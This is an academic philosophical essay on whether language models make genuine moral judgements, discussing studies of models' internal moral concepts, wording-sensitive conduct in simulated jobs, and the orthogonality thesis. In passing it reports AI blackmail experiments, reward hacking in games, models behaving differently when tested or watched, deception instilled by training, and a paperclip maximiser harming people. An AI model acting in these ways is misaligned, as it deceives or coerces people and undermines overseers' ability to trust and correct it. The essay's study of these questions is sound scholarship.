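Armstrong and Mindermann suggested that we could choose between explanations of an agent's behaviour if we could see how it reached its decisions. Seeing this is difficult with people but partly possible with a language model, because researchers can record the numbers it computes as it processes text.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models distinguish types of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, as people do. For each type, they gave a model stories about that concern and stories about others, then subtracted the average internal state for the second group from the average for the first. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space corresponding to that concern. They then checked whether, for example, Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care lay further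 along the care direction than other posts did. The models separated the types of concern in a way that matched human judgements, and they had largely learned to do so from predicting text, before developers trained them to be helpful. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state along one of the directions, its moral answers shifted predictably.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that models merely mimic moral language. It is good evidence that the models have some internal organisation that helps produce their verdicts, but a detached judge has that too. If we could examine the brain of the anthropologist who studies sacrilege, we would presumably find something that distinguishes sacrilege from ordinary rudeness. Tampering with it would presumably change what she told us about the tribe, but it wouldn't follow that she thinks sacrilege is wrong.

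### From words to conduct

Studies that claim to compare a model's values with its conduct often compare only two kinds of text. According to Yu and colleagues, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, by Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, found gaps between the abstract principles that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed and the models' judgements about concrete cases. But hypocrisy means failing to do what one recommends, and someone whose judgements don't match his principles may only be confused.

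The same problem affects a larger and more recent study, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had another model grade the reasoning on Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86 per cent of the answers fell into the top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles. The researchers put the figure for humans at about 20 per cent. They suggest that models have learned to talk like moral philosophers without going through the development that such talk normally reflects, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

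They also compared the reasons a model gave with the action it recommended. The two were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models, among them GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, combined high-stage reasons with choices more typical of lower stages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage may recommend for or against stealing the drug. The models also only recommended actions and did not take them, so the association is evidence of how consistent their writing is and hardly any evidence of their motives.

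Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, came closer to testing conduct. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs where the model had to act or decline to act by using a software tool. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. The researchers considered both choices defensible and tested only whether a model behaved consistently. They wrote five versions of each scenario that differed in wording but not in any morally relevant way, and five levels of seriousness, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. Each model went through 10,500 trials.

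No model behaved coherently in all three jobs. At the same level of seriousness, rewording alone could change how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. Libert and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment on whether models would resort to blackmail. In that experiment, whether the text gave the model a name or called it "the AI system" mattered more than whether the model's goals were under threat.

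A shift of 99 points means that the model almost always acted on one version and almost never on another, so the wording determined its choice. A person torn between two defensible courses would instead waver whichever version she read. That was the largest shift, and the researchers had no human participants for comparison. Still, it undermines calculations like the one about sharers and imitators, because a model may have no single rate at which it acts rightly.

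The researchers conclude that such models aren't yet the kind of thing that could be aligned with anyone's values. Three scripted scenarios with one decision in each are too little evidence for that conclusion. The scenarios were also recognisably artificial. If a model's behaviour depends on features that distinguish tests from real use, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. The same is true of an imitator who suspects that someone is watching.

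Further training could provide a sharper test of whether moral judgement and conduct go together. Suppose developers train a model on a narrow task and find that it now deceives people in many unrelated situations. They should then ask it the earlier moral questions again. If it still answers that deceit is wrong, and identifies subtle cases of deceit as well as before, it resembles Joyce's Eugenie, whose verdicts stayed the same when her motives changed. If it has begun to defend deceit, the training has altered something that its verdicts and conduct share. We can't assume either result, because Yu and colleagues found that training after the prediction stage changes how a model organises some moral concepts but not others.

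### What would motivate a machine?

Before language models of this kind existed, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) asked in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* what an engineer would have to build to make a machine that makes moral judgements. An engineer who believes in objective moral facts might hope for a "moral microscope" that detects them. But we could check its results only against our own moral judgements, and it is unclear why we should trust it when its results differed from them. A more modest engineer would simulate what people do when they make moral judgements, as a forecasting model simulates the weather. Language models clearly belong to this second project.

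Even that project depends on the dispute about motivation. If internalism is true, the engineer must give the machine both the ability to tell right from wrong and motives that match its verdicts. Frank and Klincewicz think this would be far harder, partly because nobody knows what motivation would be in a machine. An externalist could stop once the machine judged correctly, since externalists think that psychopaths make moral judgements without caring about them. Frank and Klincewicz therefore recommend externalism and cognitivism to the engineer as the least demanding combination, though they concede that being easy to implement doesn't make a view correct.

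An internalist and an externalist could agree about everything a language model would ever do and disagree only about whether to call its verdicts moral judgements.

Developers have since given models tools, so a model can now report the chemical leak or shut the valve. Shutting the valve may not show that the model wants to prevent harm. A satnav works out a new route each time the driver takes a wrong turn, but we don't suppose that it cares about arriving late. We might be more inclined to say that a model wants something if it pursued the same goal in many situations, by means nobody had taught it, and gave up other goals for it. We look for roughly the same pattern in people, and the findings about wording suggest that current models don't yet show it where morality is concerned.

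Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system without any conscious experience could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of what is good. They don't think current systems have either, and doubt that either will appear unless someone deliberately builds it in. They are cautious partly because a person has such capacities over a whole life, whereas a model may run for only a few minutes. Requiring the capacities to last seems sensible, since we would hesitate to call a person just if their sense of justice lasted only one conversation.

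### Intelligence and goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. His best-known example is a machine far cleverer than any human whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. If the thesis is true, a machine could understand morality better than anyone and have no goal of acting morally.

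Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the thesis against two objections. Olle Häggström described an argument that uses internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates. If there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a machine vastly more intelligent than us would presumably know them too, and if internalism is true, it would then want to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism and about 41 per cent favoured internalism, though it is unclear how many favoured both.

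Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict what a clever machine will do. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could accept that this was possible and say that the machine's statement didn't express a sincere moral judgement. Dung is right, and it would be a mistake to infer that a machine makes sincere moral judgements just because it says the things that people who make them say.

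Peter Railton raised a less abstract objection in 2020. He suggested that learning to respond to facts that matter for knowledge and learning to respond to facts that matter morally may have a common root. A child learning what other people know and want is also learning what hurts them. If the two do share a root, a system with high general intelligence might well be sensitive to moral considerations too, and we might not be able to remove that sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton based this partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He claimed only that the two kinds of learning may be hard to separate, which leaves open the possibility of an intelligent but immoral machine.

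Dung answers that moral understanding doesn't bring moral motivation. The paperclip machine might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and be able to reconsider its goal, but it has no motive to change the goal because that would mean fewer paperclips. People sometimes revise their deepest aims after reflection. To explain why a machine wouldn't, Dung suggests that its final goal may be more like our need for food and oxygen, which we don't reason ourselves out of, or that humans and machines may differ in this respect.

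This answer works if Railton meant only that intelligent systems will be good at moral reasoning. It works less well if being "appropriately responsive" to suffering includes being moved by it. Railton would then be suggesting that systems learn moral understanding and motivation together. Dung can't refute that by pointing out that the two are different, because different skills can still be learned together, as reading and writing usually are.

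Dung's further argument does address this, because it is about how developers train machines. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to get as much reward as it can, and the developers can choose to reward almost anything. Some programs that were supposed to play a video game learned to score more by going round in circles, and became very good at it. So a program's skill seems independent of its goal, at least for simple tasks. Dung admits that it is an open question whether rewarding just anything could produce the wide range of abilities that people have.

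Language models provide some evidence on the first half of Railton's suggestion. They picked up moral concepts while learning to predict text in general, without special lessons, as he might have expected. But their grasp of these concepts seems only loosely linked to general ability, since the tiny Llama model listed nearly as many of the philosophers' considerations as much more capable models did. The studies provide very little evidence on the second half, whether concern comes with the learning, because most of them measured only what models write.

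### What each theory would make of such a model

An externalist who thinks that machines can have beliefs can say that a language model has moral beliefs but doesn't care about them, as he says about Patrick, who agreed that he ought to help the stranger but couldn't be bothered. The reversals that Wasson and colleagues found should then worry him more than any lack of motivation. Patrick has a settled opinion about the stranger, but if a model treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty when cruelty comes first and as less bad when it comes second, it is hard to say which it believes. An externalist would also have a problem if developers found that they could never change a model's conduct without changing its verdicts, because he holds that the two depend on separate states.

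An unconditional internalist will say that the model makes no moral judgements unless its verdicts motivate it. He can compare its use of "wrong" with that of Hare's criminal, who meant only what other people call wrong, and add that the model takes its use of the word from a whole civilisation. The present studies don't refute him, because models whose responses change with the wording don't seem to be motivated by their verdicts in any settled way. He would have more difficulty with a model that gave the same verdicts and reasons however the question was worded, sometimes corrected our mistakes, and had no tendency at all to act on what it said. He could still deny that it was judging anything, but this would look more and more like a decision about how to use the word "judge".

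Sensibility theorists hold that we can perceive values only through trained human responses, so they should expect a machine without such responses to go wrong sooner or later, like the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. They would have predicted the result of the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues. But they should be uneasy about how far models have come. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that the best models probably reason about morality better than the median human, and that they appear to have the kind of moral perception that until recently seemed inconceivable in a machine. This is one observer's impression, though the view is no longer eccentric.

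McDowell could reply that the models learned from people who do have the responses. A person blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from the sighted, but this doesn't show that anyone could have discovered colours without eyes. Similarly, human writing may contain enough traces of what people found cruel for a machine to follow them without perceiving cruelty itself. This is a good defence of sensibility theory, but it doesn't support premise 1 of the training argument, which is about what a learner needs in order to judge reliably. That premise is doubtful if the learner can rely on other people's responses instead of her own. A defender might say that adjusting a model's outputs counts as training its responses. But then a model can be trained without caring about anybody, which instead casts doubt on premise 2, that whoever has been trained sees cases as calling for action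 or feeling.

The models' failures with wording and clutter still give premise 1 some support. A demanding test would be to give a model the full record of an ordinary week at a dental surgery and ask for a summary, without mentioning right and wrong in the request. If the record showed that one dentist slows down whenever a patient grips the chair, most careful readers would want to mention that dentist, and the test would be whether the model does too.
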